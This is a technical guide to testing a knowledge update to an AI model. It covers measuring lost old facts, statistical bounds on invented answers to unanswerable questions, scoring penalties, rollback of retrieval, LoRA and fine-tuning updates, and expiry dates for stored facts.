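For the two sets of old facts, the operator should choose questions that the old version answers correctly in repeated samples. Because every question starts out correct, any random variation will look like a loss. The operator can measure that variation by running the old version on the same questions again. If the old version misses 6 of 400 questions on the second run and the new version misses 30, the update probably accounts for about 24 of the new version's misses.

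The operator should record each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, along with the model's stated confidence, if available. They should then compare the two versions' answers question by question and check the wrong ones for signs of leakage.

The test questions must stay out of the training data, and the operator should store them and the results outside the developer's platform. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026.

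### How many unanswerable questions are enough?

Suppose the new version invents nothing in 300 unanswerable questions. Its true rate of invention could still be above zero. If that rate is $f$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no inventions in $n$ questions is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05,\qquad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

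For $n=300$, the bound is 0.99%. It would be about 3% with 100 questions and about 0.3% with 1,000. A single invention in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many such questions customers ask. If an assistant receives 50,000 questions a month and 2% of them are unanswerable, a 1% rate means ten invented answers a month.

The calculation is valid only if the questions are independent. Ten wordings of each of 30 questions make 300 prompts, but if the model responds the same way to all ten wordings, the test has only 30 independent questions and the bound is 9.5%. The operator should vary the subject as well as the wording, asking about offices, products, dates and people that do not exist. The bound also applies only to the kinds of question in the test, so the best test questions are real customer questions that cannot be answered from the documents.

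### How accuracy and wrong answers can rise together

The next table shows invented results for an update that adds many new chief executives. Each cell gives the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Question set | Questions | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | 200 | 10, 90, 100 | 180, 15, 5 |
| Consequences | 200 | 20, 80, 100 | 110, 70, 20 |
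| Old facts near the new ones | 200 | 170, 10, 20 | 150, 40, 10 |
| Unrelated old facts | 200 | 180, 8, 12 | 174, 18, 8 |
| Unanswerable neighbours | 300 | 0, 6, 294 | 0, 150, 150 |
| Total | 1,100 | 380, 194, 526 | 614, 293, 193 |

The share of correct answers rises from 34.5% to 55.8%, and the share of wrong answers rises from 17.6% to 26.6%. Without the last set, the update would seem to improve both shares, because wrong answers to the other 800 questions fall from 188 to 143.

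Which version scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The update adds 234 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so the two versions score the same at a penalty of $234/99$, or about 2.4 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 70%. An operator who wants 75% certainty would subtract 3 points for each wrong answer, giving the old version −202 and the new one −265.

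The total also depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains, and questions about nonexistent offices will rarely be as common among customers as in this test. It is safer to choose a passing score for each set of questions in advance. The operator might require correct answers on 95% of the new facts and no invented answers to the 300 unanswerable questions. This update would fail both requirements.

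Something similar happened between two commercial models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions therefore rose from

$$0.636\times34.6\%=22.0\%\quad\text{to}\quad0.726\times32.8\%=23.8\%.$$

On 6,000 questions, the newer model gave about 108 more right answers and 108 more wrong ones, so the two models had the same net score. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the newer model would score about 3.6 percentage points lower.

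Accuracy can also rise while the hallucination rate falls. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 4 points and the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Both comparisons are between models that differ in many ways, so they do not isolate the effect of adding facts.

### Keeping a version to go back to

For each version of the system, the operator should save the exact model name, any trained weights, the document collection, the standing instructions, the search settings and the test results together. OpenAI warns that behaviour changes between snapshots of a model, so a dated name such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" is safer than a general one that may later point to a different snapshot.

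How easily the operator can undo an update depends on the method. With retrieval, restoring the previous documents is enough. With LoRA, the operator can remove the correction $BA$ and recover the original weights exactly, unless someone has merged the two and discarded the original. Full fine-tuning, continued pretraining and direct editing all require a saved copy of the original weights. Editing the fact back changes the weights again and may do further damage, so it does not replace a saved copy.

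OpenAI's service keeps a usable checkpoint, or saved copy, from each of the last three epochs of a training job. These help if the last epoch did the most damage. But in a ten-epoch run, the service doesn't keep copies from the first seven epochs, and one of those might have retained more of the old facts. Short runs with a test after each would avoid this.

Reverting to the earlier model also restores its outdated answers. If the operator withdraws an update because the model has begun to invent office managers, the model will name Pell again. A line about Marrant in the standing instructions can supply the correct answer while the operator prepares a better update.

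For regular updates, keeping a complete list of current facts and retraining the original model on it each time is probably better than training the latest model on each new batch. This is an inference from the experiments with successive updates, in which models lost earlier facts as they learned later ones. Starting from the original model requires more training, but it lets the operator leave out a bad batch without undoing the updates that came after it.

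Providers eventually retire commercial models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least June 9, 2027. An operator who plans to return to an older model needs to check how long it will remain available.

### Expiry dates and later checks

A fact in a document can carry a date after which someone must check it. The record for Tarnwick might list Marrant's name and position, a start date of September 1, 2026, the announcement as the source, and a next check date of March 1, 2027. Once the check date passes, a program can alert staff or tell the model to say the information may be out of date. The program should not delete the record, because customers may still ask who ran the company in 2026.

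The interval between checks determines how many outdated facts remain. If a share $r$ of the facts changes each year and the operator checks them every $T$ years, the average share out of date is roughly $rT/2$. Say that 10% of chief executives change each year and the operator checks every three months. Then

$$0.10\times0.25/2=1.25\%,$$

or two or three names in a list of 200. Checking once a year would leave about ten out of date on average.

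Training cannot make a fact in the weights expire on a set date. A model trained on a fact that holds "until March 2027" may repeat the phrase, but it will not stop stating the fact when March 2027 arrives. The operator has to keep a separate record of which facts were trained into the weights and, when one changes, either retrain the model or give it a document that overrides the old fact.

All five question sets need to be rerun after any later training, even training unrelated to Tarnwick. Training that changes the model's tone or adds facts about other companies can weaken what it learned about Marrant or make it less likely to abstain. Questions from earlier updates should stay in the test as long as their answers are still correct.

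The same applies when the operator moves to a new model. OpenAI advises running representative requests on both models before switching. The new model may have a later knowledge cutoff. For example, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7. A future model may therefore have learned about Marrant in pretraining and no longer need the announcement. It may also have learned the name of Marrant's successor, in which case an old line in the standing instructions could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
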